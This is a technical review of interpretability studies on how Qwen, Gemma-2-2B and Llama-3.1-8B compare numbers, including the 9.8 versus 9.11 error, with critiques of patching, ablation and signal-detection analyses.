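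Even that difference may be smaller than it looks. In Qwen2.5-7B, Bhardia and colleagues found no clear signal entering layer 18 and concluded that head 15 in that layer helps create it. But Hindupur and colleagues found the finished comparison in layer 15 of the instruction-tuned version, at the position of the second number. The head in layer 18 may only move that result to the last position. This is a guess, because the two studies used different prompts and number lengths, but testing only the last position would have missed the earlier comparison.

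Circuits may vary less between model sizes than between model families. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked the GPT-2 task and three others during the training of Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. Models of different sizes tended to acquire each ability after about the same amount of training text. These findings don't show that Llama or Gemma uses Qwen's plane, since Hindupur and colleagues studied only one model.

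### Equal lengths and no decimals

Within each experiment on Qwen's comparison algorithm, both numbers had the same number of digits and no decimal point, as did Bhardia and colleagues' pairs. The length heuristic therefore can't favour either number, and none of these comparisons test whether a model knows that the first 1 after the point in 9.11 stands for one tenth.

The Qwen algorithm could work perfectly and still produce the famous error if the model treated the digits after each decimal point as a whole number. It would correctly find that 11 is larger than 8, but those would be the wrong numbers to compare.

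High accuracy on random whole numbers is also weaker evidence of exact comparison than it seems. If four-digit numbers are drawn evenly from 1000 to 9999, a model that compares only the first two digits and guesses when they match will be right about 99.4% of the time. Patching in Qwen2.5-3B showed that the first digit had a strong influence for numbers of two, four and eight digits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's perfect score on two-digit pairs rules out using only the first digit for those numbers, but the interventions used only pairs with different first digits.

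### Where a comparison can go wrong

With decimals, a process like Qwen's could fail at any of four points, and each failure would leave different traces inside the model.

The model could encode the numbers incorrectly. If it represents 9.11 as larger than 9.8, its answer will be wrong even if every later step works properly. A linear probe would then return a higher value for 9.11 than for 9.8. A model might also encode a number mainly as separate digits, in which case a probe for a single size could miss the information the model uses.

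A model might represent the sizes of two decimals correctly but copy the first one wrongly to the position where it compares them. Head 14 reads from the last digit of a two-digit number, where the full number is available. The last digit of a decimal might mainly hold the part after the point, so a head reading from it would copy "8" instead of "9.8". Researchers would then find the first number's correct size somewhere at its own position but not at the second number's, where the comparison takes place.

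The comparison could fail even when both numbers are available to the model. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on measurements such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy fell sharply when the two lengths or weights were close. For close pairs of metric lengths, two cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, while the true difference in length explained only 2%. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the true differences in close pairs are all tiny. But interventions on the two cues also changed the answers, which suggests that the model weighs the cues against each other instead of converting both lengths to the same unit. A model could likewise weigh the size of a decimal against its number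 of digits. GPT-2's answers about when a war started show that a model can also fail at this point by applying the wrong order to the right number.

Finally, the model could compare the numbers correctly but lose the result during the readout. Hindupur and colleagues accidentally caused a mild version of this. After one patch to the direction in layer 15, the model should have answered 10 but wrote 102, so it chose the right position but still produced the wrong number. Researchers have also reported a late failure in Gemma-2-2B without any such patch.

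## Gemma-2-2B: a correct comparison in late layers and a wrong answer at the output

The claim that a model compares two numbers correctly and then loses the result comes mainly from one blog post. Singhvi (2025), in *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, the version of Gemma-2-2B that Google tuned to follow instructions. He concluded that the late layers represent the right answer and the last layer corrupts it, which is called the corrupted-readout hypothesis. Most of his evidence also fits a simpler explanation, in which the last layers make "Yes" more likely whatever the numbers are.

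### Yes to almost every decimal

Every prompt had the form "Question: Is a > b? Answer:", and Singhvi scored the answers by forced choice. He made six sets of 500 pairs, with one set of equal-length items and one of different-length items for each of whole numbers, decimals and character strings. The two decimals in a pair always had the same whole-number part, such as 9.34 and 9.12. The last column of the table is the average of his two accuracy figures, weighted by the number of pairs behind each.

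| Pairs | Accuracy when Yes is right | Accuracy when No is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals, equal length | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| Decimals, different length | 100% | 15% | 58% |
| Whole numbers, equal length | 99% | 74% | 86% |
| Whole numbers, different length | 99% | 71% | 85% |
| Strings, equal length | 27% | 76% | 51% |
| Strings, different length | 13% | 85% | 46% |

The model answers Yes to nearly every decimal comparison. It would probably answer Yes both to "Is 9.11 > 9.8?", which is the well-known mistake, and to "Is 9.8 > 9.11?", which is correct. Someone who tried only the first question would conclude that the model ranks 9.11 above 9.8, but it may have no stable ranking of the two.

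Neither familiar shortcut is likely to cause most of these errors. Among questions whose correct answer is No, the model does worst on decimals of equal length, such as "Is 9.12 > 9.34?". There, the whole-number reading gives the right answer and the length heuristic doesn't distinguish the two numbers.

Singhvi first guessed that the model compares decimals as strings, one character at a time, which gives the right order when the whole-number parts match. He dropped the idea because the model mostly answered Yes when comparing numbers and mostly No when comparing strings. The string results also show that Gemma's tendency to answer Yes depends on what it is comparing, so it isn't a general bias towards the word "Yes".

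The apparent bias toward "Yes" may be a tendency to judge the first number larger rather than a preference for the word. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes/no answer combines a judgment about the statement with a choice of word. Because Singhvi always asked whether the first number was larger, a model that favours "Yes" and a model that tends to judge the first number larger would give the same answers. Asking "Is 9.8 < 9.11?" would separate them, since the first model would say "Yes" and the second would say "No". Without such questions, "Yes-bias" here describes only the pattern of answers, and the cause is unknown.

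### Sensitivity and bias

A model can get half its answers wrong because it can't tell true statements from false ones, or because it can tell them apart but requires too little evidence before saying Yes. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, measures these separately. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how far apart the evidence for true and false statements lies. The criterion, $c$, is where the threshold for saying Yes sits. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines them,

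$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

where $H$ is the hit rate (how often the model says Yes when Yes is right), $FA$ is the false-alarm rate (how often it says Yes when No is right), and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one means that the model says Yes too easily.

For whole numbers of different lengths, the hit rate is 0.99. The model gets 71% of the No cases right, so its false-alarm rate is 0.29. These rates convert to 2.33 and −0.55, which gives

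$$d' = 2.33 + 0.55 \approx 2.9, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(2.33 - 0.55) \approx -0.9$$

The evidence for true and false statements is well separated, at 2.9 standard deviations apart, but the threshold is 0.9 standard deviations too low. With the same evidence, a neutral threshold would raise accuracy from 85% to about 93%.

The decimals need an adjustment because their hit rate is exactly 1, which makes $z$ infinite. The usual one is the log-linear correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also uses. It adds 0.5 to the number of Yes answers and 1 to the number of trials, so 254 hits out of 254 become 254.5 out of 255. The table uses the correction only for decimals, and it would barely change the results for whole numbers.

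| Pairs | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ | Accuracy with a neutral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, equal length | 3.0 | −0.8 | 93% |
| Whole numbers, different length | 2.9 | −0.9 | 93% |
| Decimals, different length | 1.9 | −2.0 | 82% |
| Decimals, equal length | 1.2 | −2.2 | 73% |
| Strings, equal length | 0.1 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Strings, different length | −0.1 | 1.1 | 48% |

The model's overall accuracy was about 50% on both strings and equal-length decimals, but for different reasons. It has almost no ability to order strings. It has some ability to order equal-length decimals, but a strong bias hides most of it. Decimals are also harder for it than whole numbers even after accounting for the bias, so bias can't fully explain its errors on decimals.

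The decimal values are rough. For different-length decimals, a true hit rate of 99% would give a sensitivity of 1.3 and a rate of 99.99% would give 2.7, but a test with about 250 trials can't distinguish well between those rates. The formulas also assume that the evidence for true statements varies as much as the evidence for false ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions and found that this assumption failed in every condition.

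Gemma's No answers also indicate that its output still contains some information about decimals. It answered No on only about 13 of the 500 equal-length pairs, and was right every time. If those answers had fallen randomly among the pairs, the chance of all of them being right would be less than 1 in 2,000. On the different-length pairs, it answered No about 37 times, again always correctly.

Cacioli argues that a model with poor sensitivity needs better training, while one that discriminates well but has a badly placed threshold only needs recalibration.

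### The peak at layer 23

Singhvi used a form of the logit lens to read an answer from each layer, from 0 to 25, and scored those answers to find where the model goes wrong. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of the layers, peaked at 80% to 90% around layer 23, and then fell. By layer 25 it was close to chance for decimals.

He took this as evidence that the late layers hold a correct comparison and the final step ruins it. But he also tracked the stream's average lean towards Yes or No, and accuracy changes with it. The stream leans slightly towards Yes from layer 3 to layer 14 and much more strongly by layer 19. It returns to neutral by layer 23, where accuracy peaks, and moves towards Yes again in layers 24 and 25, where accuracy drops.

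A shift in the threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose that, after layer 23, two true statements have Yes-minus-No gaps of 3 and 1, and two false ones have gaps of −1 and −3. All four answers are right. If the later layers add 4 to every gap, the gaps become 7, 5, 3 and 1, and every answer becomes Yes. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the true statements still have the largest gaps and subtracting 4 would make every answer correct again. If the later layers instead changed the gaps to 2, 5, 6 and 1, no threshold could separate true from false. The comparison itself would be damaged only in this second case, but Singhvi's accuracy curve would look the same in both.

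The same effect appears in models that make predictions from tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) applied such models' final decoder to the states after each layer. From the middle layers on, the final decoder ranked cases as well as decoders made for each layer, but it was much less accurate at a fixed threshold.

Singhvi's analysis of the last layer is evidence that the comparison survives there. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. At the last layer, the two strongest directions accounted for more than half of the variation. True and false statements about numbers formed clearly separate groups along these directions, but true and false statements about strings didn't. For decimals, the groups were clearer one layer earlier, so the last layer may blur the comparison somewhat.

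The direction separating the states for true statements from those for false ones was also nearly the same across the number sets (cosine similarity above 0.85), except for whole numbers of different lengths. This suggests that the model uses the same comparison for decimals and whole numbers. However, the readout may not use this direction, even though it separates the states.

### Skipping the last layer

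Singhvi then used activation patching to replace values in different parts of layer 25, the last layer, with those from the matching parts of layer 24, and measured accuracy again. Replacing either the residual stream at the end of the layer or the values in its MLP raised accuracy a great deal. The other replacements made no difference or lowered accuracy.

Replacing the final stream with layer 24's repeats the logit lens test. Only the readout comes after layer 25, so the patch skips the last layer, just as the lens does at layer 24. If the lens gave the right answer there, the patch has to help, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

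The formula Singhvi gives for his lens leaves out the rescaling before the readout. In Gemma, the rescaling also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so leaving it out could change the lens's reading from Yes to No. The patched run includes the rescaling and still shows an improvement, so the omission probably isn't what made layer 25 look worse than layer 24.

The MLP replacement is more informative because it leaves the last layer's attention in place, which points to the MLP as the part that lowers accuracy. But a neuron in layer 24 has no particular relation to the neuron with the same number in layer 25, so the new values don't mean much in their new position. The improvement therefore shows that the MLP's normal contribution was harmful on these questions. It could be damaging the comparison or adding a push towards Yes.

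### Removing 50 neurons

The last experiment looked for the neurons responsible. Singhvi started from the margin $m$, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and estimated how much each neuron in the last MLP changed it:

$$c_j = h_j\,(w_j \cdot g)$$

Here $h_j$ is how strongly neuron $j$ responds, $w_j$ is the direction it writes, and $g$ is the gradient, which describes how the margin changes when the residual stream changes slightly. He then flipped the sign of the result when No was right, so a negative score means the neuron pushed towards the wrong answer.

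Setting the 50 most harmful of the 9,216 neurons to zero clearly improved accuracy, and zeroing only about 10 gave a smaller improvement. The gains were largest for whole numbers of equal length and decimals of different lengths. Equal-length decimals had the most room to improve but weren't among the biggest gains, perhaps because the 50 neurons accounted for only part of the strong push towards Yes there.

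Choosing and testing neurons on the same pairs can exaggerate the benefit of ablating them, so Singhvi also chose neurons on one part of the data and tested the ablation on the rest. The results were similar. This experiment is the best-controlled part of the study. It shows that the neurons affect new pairs of the same kind, but it doesn't show what they do, because the held-out questions had the same wording and produced the same lean towards Yes.

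The same five neurons rank as the most harmful in all four number sets, which suggests a common influence rather than a problem with decimals in particular. The 50 neurons that Singhvi removed include 27 of the 30 most harmful for equal-length decimals and 27 of the 30 for equal-length whole numbers. They include only 17 of the 30 for different-length decimals, so other neurons may have an effect specific to that set.

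A constant push towards Yes can't easily explain the rankings, though. Yes was right for about half the pairs in each set, so if a neuron pushed equally hard towards Yes on every pair, its helpful and harmful effects would nearly cancel in the average. To get a strongly negative average, it would have to push harder towards Yes when No was right. This assumes that Singhvi averaged the scores over all pairs. If he did, these neurons respond to something about the comparison.

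A layer can count as harmful and still preserve the comparison. Suppose the last layer halves every margin and adds 2. A true statement's margin goes from 2 to 3, and a false one's goes from −2 to 1. The layer counts as harmful because it adds 3 to the false statement and only 1 to the true one, and the model now answers Yes to both. But the true statement still has the higher margin, so moving the threshold for Yes to between 1 and 3 would make both answers correct.

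A similar effect occurs in GPT-2. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that when the model names a country's capital, the last MLP suppresses the right answer by pulling the output towards a safe, average prediction. Subtracting a constant vector from the final residual stream reduced the problem. The paper suggests that the last layer does this because it limits the training loss from confident wrong predictions, but calls this explanation "anecdotal" because it covers only the GPT-2 family.

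### How to tell a lost comparison from a shifted threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made the measurement missing from the Gemma study, but on a different task. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered Yes every time, so it scored 50%.

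Although the model's margins were all positive, a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7% of the time. This percentage is called the AUC, and 50% would be no better than chance. A linear probe on an earlier layer reached 96.4%, so the output had lost only a little of the information. Moving the threshold raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues chose the threshold on 29 types of logical argument and tested it on a thirtieth, repeating this for each type.

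They use the two AUC values to distinguish three failures:

| AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What went wrong | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The threshold is in the wrong place | One number added to the margin |
| Near 50% | High | The readout misses the result | Access to the internal state |
| Low | Low | The probe finds no result to recover | Neither of these |

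For Gemma, the test would be to record the margins for the 2,000 number pairs after layers 23, 24 and 25 and compute the AUC at each layer. If the AUC stays high while accuracy falls, the threshold has shifted, but if the AUC falls too, the last layers damage the comparison itself. A quicker test is to subtract the median margin within each set, so that about half of the answers become Yes. In Qwen3-0.6B, this worked exactly as well as the fitted threshold.

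Without those margins, we can judge only roughly from the accuracy table. Correcting the threshold at the output would bring accuracy on whole numbers to about 93%, at least as good as the 80% to 90% Singhvi found inside the model. So there is little sign that the model loses the comparison, and the bias alone can explain most of the errors. For decimals, the same correction would give about 73% to 82%. The model may lose some of the comparison there, but the hit rates are too uncertain to confirm the difference.

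A model can have both problems at once. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) measured how much accuracy models gain from a better rule for choosing among their logits, and how much more they gain when the answer is read from their internal state. On CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech, the better rule added about 20 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio, and reading the internal state added another 6. For Phi-4-MM the gains were about 8 and 37 points. Qwen2.5-Omni gained a lot from both, with 21 and 14 points.

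In a more serious kind of failure, a model ranks false statements above true ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that bias can't cause this, because moving a threshold doesn't change the ranking. He found such reversals when he asked models whether German texts had human or AI authors. Villuri and colleagues found another when they replaced Yes and No with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 3%, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. Singhvi's results give no reason to think that Gemma reverses the comparison, because its sensitivity was positive for all four kinds of number pairs.

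If the last layers mainly shift the threshold towards Yes, that shift doesn't explain why models answered "9.11" to "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?", because the answer to that question isn't Yes or No. Singhvi tested only the yes/no form. Removing the same 50 neurons and asking the open question, with the numbers in both orders, would show whether those neurons contribute to this error.

### Yes-bias in other models

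Language models don't all lean towards Yes as Gemma does. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards No on yes/no datasets, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found one in answers to English questions about legal texts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases towards Yes or No, depending on the model.

Model size seems to affect bias more consistently. In *RBCorr*, larger models were usually less biased than smaller ones of the same family. Villuri and colleagues used a test in which half of the conclusions were valid, and found that all of Qwen3-0.6B's margins favoured Yes, compared with 46.5% for the 4B model and 53.1% for the 8B model. Gemma fits this pattern so far. When Bhardia and colleagues asked the 9B Gemma model almost the same question, it made almost no mistakes on whole numbers, so it cannot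 have had a large bias there.

Some large commercial models still contradict themselves when someone reverses a comparison. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. By a strict criterion, GPT-4o-mini gave biased, contradictory answers on 13.5% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. The direction of the bias depended on the type of question. Answer bias can therefore survive in stronger models, but the study doesn't show that they make Gemma's mistake with numbers, because they had to recall facts and wrote out their reasoning before answering.

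Instruction tuning could have caused Gemma's bias, but nobody seems to have checked the untuned version. Evidence from other models is mixed. The untuned Qwen3-0.6B already favoured Yes on nearly every question. Laubrock compared six models before and after instruction tuning and found that tuning made their answers about authorship less accurate on average. However, it also corrected answers about negated statements in several models whose internal states already separated true from false before tuning.

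### A result without a replication

No one appears to have published a replication of the Gemma-2-2B study. Bhardia and colleagues came closest, but they tested neither Gemma-2-2B nor decimals. Singhvi did the original study in about 15 hours, tested one model on one form of question, and published the results on his personal blog without peer review.

The prompt may have contributed to the bias. Singhvi gave a model tuned for conversation a plain line ending in "Answer:". When Villuri and colleagues gave the tuned Qwen3-0.6B a similar plain prompt, the AUC of its margin fell to 60%, though the tuned 4B model did well. The choice of tokens also matters. Bhardia and colleagues scored "Yes" and "No" with a space in front, because that is how their models would continue the prompt. If Singhvi scored them without the space, he compared two tokens that Gemma would rarely write at that point, and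 their logits might favour "Yes" for reasons unrelated to Gemma's normal answers.

These doubts would be easy to resolve, since Singhvi has published his code and data and the model is small. A replication could run the same pairs in the chat format, with "<" as well as ">", and record the margin at every layer. It could also put four solved comparisons before each question. In Qwen3-0.6B, four worked examples raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, almost entirely by moving the threshold. If Gemma's accuracy rose similarly on decimals where No is right, that would be strong evidence that the comparison had reached the output even without the examples.

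## Llama-3.1-8B: two attempts to locate and repair the 9.8 and 9.11 error

Two studies have looked inside a model for the cause of the original error, the answer "9.11" to the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" This question doesn't ask for a yes or no, so Gemma's bias toward "Yes" can't be the cause. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each found a change to the model's internal values that made the right answer much more common, but they changed different parts of the model and suggest different causes.

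### A description for every neuron

The research lab Transluce published the earlier study in October 2024 to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons are active while a model answers. In *Monitor*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama about 9.8 and 9.11. The tool displayed groups of neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses, which correspond to reading "9.11" as a date or as a verse.

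Monitor uses a database of descriptions to explain what each neuron is "for". Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* how they built it for all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model. For each neuron, they first collected the passages from chatbot conversations and web pages that produced its most extreme values. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini then read 10 to 20 of these passages and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It repeated this with varying samples to produce 25 descriptions per neuron.

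They chose among the 25 descriptions by training another model to predict the neuron's value at every token of new passages, given only the description. They kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real values. The average correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. At about 4.6 cents per neuron, the whole database would have cost roughly $21,000.

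Each neuron has two descriptions, because neurons in Llama can take negative as well as positive values. A neuron's value is the product of two readings of the residual stream $z$:

$$\phi(z) = \text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

SiLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The other factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add its fixed direction to the stream or subtract it. In one example from Choi and colleagues, a neuron had its most positive values on phrases such as "Eastern" and "east coast" and its most negative values on places in the Pacific Northwest.

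The descriptions summarise only the passages with the most extreme values, but Choi and colleagues report that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on more moderate ones. For example, a neuron might respond very strongly to "John 3:16" and weakly to many other pairs of short numbers. The database would label it a Bible neuron, although it could be doing something more general on 9.11.

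### Switching off the Bible-verse neurons

Meng and colleagues tested the suspicion about Bible verses on 1,280 queries that compared decimals. Llama got 55% of them right. The researchers then searched the database for the 500 neurons whose descriptions best matched the phrase "bible verses", set those neurons to zero and reran the queries. Accuracy rose to 76%. When they switched off random neurons instead, it stayed between 54% and 57%. Switching off a combined set of suspect neurons gave 79% according to the study's figure and 77% according to its text, only slightly better than switching off the verse neurons alone.

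The increase from 55% to 76% means about 270 more right answers on the 1,280 queries, far too many to be chance. It is also large for a change to only 500 neurons, about 0.1% of the total. The selection method avoids one weakness of the Gemma study. Singhvi picked neurons because they pushed towards wrong answers on number pairs, while Meng and colleagues picked them by their descriptions, without using their effect on the queries.

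The random neurons are a weak control because most neurons in a language model have little to do with any particular question, so switching off 500 of them should change almost nothing. A stronger control would use neurons that are just as active on the two numerals but have descriptions unrelated to the Bible, such as prices or page numbers. If switching those off also raised accuracy to 76%, the Bible-related neurons would have no special role.

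*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) made the control stricter in a different way, by comparing a selected neuron with 100 random neurons that write equally large vectors into the residual stream. The model could choose any number from 1 to 40, so 17 was always a valid answer. Setting the selected neuron to zero raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77% in Qwen3-4B and from 15% to 95% in Qwen3-8B. Setting any one of the random neurons to zero raised it by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

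In that experiment, switching off a single neuron changed which number the model wrote, even though no comparison was involved. The 500 verse neurons could likewise affect which numerals Llama tends to write rather than how it compares them, which is another way a repair can be misleading.

### What the verse neurons might be doing

Meng and colleagues suggest three explanations for their result. Llama may treat 9.8 and 9.11 as Bible verses, in which case 9.11 comes later and seems larger. The verse neurons may just interfere with the comparison, in which case any strong but irrelevant association would make Llama worse at comparing numbers. Or the neurons may have several roles, and the one that causes the error may have nothing to do with the Bible.

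Verse reading is the most specific of these, and it resembles the software-version explanation, since in both the digits after the point are ordered as whole numbers. But the repair isn't stronger evidence for it than for the others. In every pair that Meng and colleagues tested, the shorter decimal was the larger number, so anything that shifted Llama towards shorter numerals would raise its score, even if the model understood decimals no better.

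If the unaltered Llama had always followed the length heuristic, it would have got every query wrong. It got 55% right, so any account of the error also has to explain why it often chose the right number.

Two more kinds of pairs would help to separate the explanations:

| Pair | Larger number | If the neurons impose verse order | If they distract the model | If removing them favours shorter numerals |
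|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | accuracy rises | accuracy rises | accuracy rises |
| 9.8 and 9.05 | 9.8 | no gain | accuracy rises | accuracy rises |
| 9.1 and 9.85 | 9.85 | no gain | accuracy rises | accuracy falls |

Verse order already gives the right answer for the last two pairs, because 8 is larger than 5 and 85 is larger than 1. Removing it can't help there and might hurt, because the model would lose a cue that leads to the right answer, though for the wrong reason. The table omits the idea that the neurons have several roles because it makes no prediction until someone specifies the other roles.

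A Monitor user soon reported a similar repair for another error. In a comment on the LessWrong post *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*, the user describes asking Llama how many rs are in "berry" and getting zero. Monitor showed neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed these neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

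This case has the same ambiguity. Llama may have interpreted the question as being about rupees, in which case zero would be the correct count for "berry". The neurons may also have simply interfered with the answer. The comment reports only one question and mentions no attempt to suppress other neurons, so it is much weaker evidence than Transluce's 1,280 queries.

### A prompt format that reverses the answer

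Chatbot users had noticed in 2024 that wording could change the answer. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tried to find where in Llama such a change takes effect. He reports that the model always chose 9.11 with its chat format or a question-and-answer format, and always chose 9.8 with a plain format ending in "Answer:".

He then patched internal values from a run in the plain format into a run in a failing format. Replacing the attention part of layer 10 was enough to make the model choose 9.8. Patching attention values from a failing run into a plain-format run made the model answer 9.11.

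A change that can both correct the error and cause it is better evidence than one that only corrects it. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from giving a wrong answer, but damage is less likely to also turn a right answer into that specific wrong one. If the result holds, layer 10's attention carries information that differs between the formats and influences the model's choice. That information could be about the numbers themselves, or about the format, which later layers use to decide how to read the numbers.

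The position of layer 10 fits the second possibility slightly better. When Bhardia and colleagues tested whole numbers in Llama 3 8B, a signal separating Yes from No was visible at the last position by layer 13. Layer 10 is earlier, so the transplant may change what the model compares rather than the result of the comparison. The evidence is weak because the two studies used different versions of the model and different questions.

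Sandoval's appendices contradict each other about one prompt, which leaves some doubt about the basic finding. In one appendix, he gives a prompt with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it as his plain format, on which the model was always right. In another, he lists the same prompt as the question-and-answer format, on which the model should always be wrong. A model that always picks its most probable token would give the same answer each time, so both can't be true. The contrast between the chat format and the prompt ending in "Answer:" doesn't have this problem, but someone would need to rerun the prompts to know which formats fail.

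The printed prompts also always name 9.8 first, so a format that made Llama favour the first number would look the same as one that let it compare decimals correctly. Asking "Which is bigger: 9.11 or 9.8?" in each format would distinguish the two explanations.

### One prompt, a thousand times

Sandoval reports a success rate of 100% in 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.7% to 100%. But he ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, and processed one prompt at a time to keep the runs identical. Under those settings the same prompt should produce the same text every time, so repeating it adds no new evidence. The interval reflects only this consistency and doesn't indicate how often the repair would work on other numbers.

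The repair looks weakest on other numbers. Sandoval tried five pairs and reports success on four, or 80%, but Llama had already got three of those four right without the transplant. Of the two pairs it had got wrong, the transplant repaired 9.8 and 9.11, the original pair, but not 10.9 and 10.11.

He suggests that tokenisation may explain the failure on 10.9 and 10.11. That seems unlikely, because Llama 3 splits 10.11 into "10", "." and "11", so this pair has the same number of tokens in the same arrangement as 9.8 and 9.11.

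The paper also compares error rates across models, but its stated method can't produce the rates it reports. Sandoval writes that he ran each model ten times at temperature zero, and he lists error rates such as 95% for the untuned Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for a tuned Gemma model. Ten runs can only give multiples of 10%, and at temperature zero they should all give the same answer, so each rate should be 0% or 100%. The reported rates must come from some other procedure, so they can't support his conclusion that instruction tuning fixes the error in Gemma and makes it worse in Llama.

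The transplant is hard to interpret because the prompts have different lengths. Sandoval patched as many positions as the shorter prompt has, counting from the start, and argues that this avoids artefacts. But the chat format puts four tokens before the question to mark the beginning of the user's message. If the plain prompt ends in "Answer:", whatever the model computed at the "11" of 9.11 would be copied onto the word "or" in the chat run, and the chat run's own "11" would come just after the last patched position.

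The paper is also unclear about what he transplanted, which affects what a successful repair would mean. In some places he describes replacing the attention weights, which determine where each head reads from, and in others the attention output, which is what the heads write into the stream. Copying the weights would make the heads read from the same positions as in the plain run, even though those positions hold different words in the chat run. Copying the output would bring in results computed from the plain prompt.

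This makes it harder to say that the transplant restored a comparison, though it doesn't prove that the transplant failed. Values for one word would have ended up on another, and they may instead have disrupted the model's representation of the chat format.

### The claim about even-numbered heads

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads. Sandoval claims that the even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison and the odd-numbered ones do something incompatible with it. According to the paper, transplanting any eight of the 16 even heads always repairs the answer, seven are never enough, and no number of odd heads works. In the introduction, however, Sandoval says the repair needs all 32 heads.

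Head numbers have no meaning before training. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads,

$$\text{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \text{head}_i(X),$$

and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that one can renumber the heads, with their weights, and get a layer that computes exactly the same thing. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share some weights, which restricts the reordering. But swapping two neighbours within a group is still allowed, and it turns an even head into an odd one.

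Training presumably makes individual heads specialise, but there is no reason for it to divide them into even- and odd-numbered heads. If 16 of the 32 heads specialised in numbers and their positions were random, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones or exactly the odd ones is about 1 in 300 million. So either Llama has a very strange property or the experiment treats even- and odd-numbered heads differently, for example because of an error in how the code selects heads.

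A simple way to distinguish these explanations would be to renumber the heads without changing what the model computes, then repeat the test. If the same heads still repaired the answer under their new numbers, the specialisation would be real. If the even numbers still worked although they now referred to different heads, the code would be selecting something else.

The paper also reports too few runs to support its claim that any eight heads are enough. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16. Sandoval describes testing every combination with 50 trials each, which would take 643,500 runs for sets of eight alone, but he gives the total as more than 3,000. That would cover about 60 combinations, which is a reasonable sample if he chose them at random.

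Small, equal contributions from each head can explain the sudden change between seven and eight heads, which Sandoval treats as a sign of a sharp computational threshold, because the output can only switch from one number to the other. Suppose 9.11 leads 9.8 by 1.5 logits and each transplanted head reduces the lead by 0.2. Seven heads reduce it by 1.4, so the answer is still 9.11. Eight reduce it by 1.6, so the answer becomes 9.8. The same explanation applies to another threshold in the paper, where replacing less than 60% of the attention pattern never worked and replacing 60% or more always did. Recording the gap between the two logits would show whether anything sudden happens inside the model.

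The claim that any eight even heads do equally well is stranger, because it would require all 16 to contribute about the same amount. But on whole numbers, the strongest head that Bhardia and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B had more than twice the effect of the next one.

*Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a summary from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where Sandoval teaches, wrongly describes the repair as a "60% accuracy improvement". In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced. Accuracy on the one repaired prompt went from 0% to 100%.

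Sandoval's repair doesn't support his suggestion that using only eight heads could cut attention computation by 75%. The repair changes only one of the model's 32 layers, and it copies values from a run in which the model has already given the right answer, so the answer is available without the repair.

His paper has apparently not been revised since August 2025 or independently replicated. But he published his code, so other researchers could check most of these points with a single graphics card.

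### Features that differ between the formats

To explain the error, Sandoval also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. He compared the 20 most active features in runs that gave right and wrong answers. The runs shared two of these features at layer 7 and 16 at layer 10. He concludes that the model separates the formats early and then mixes them again, with some shared features too strong in the failing format.

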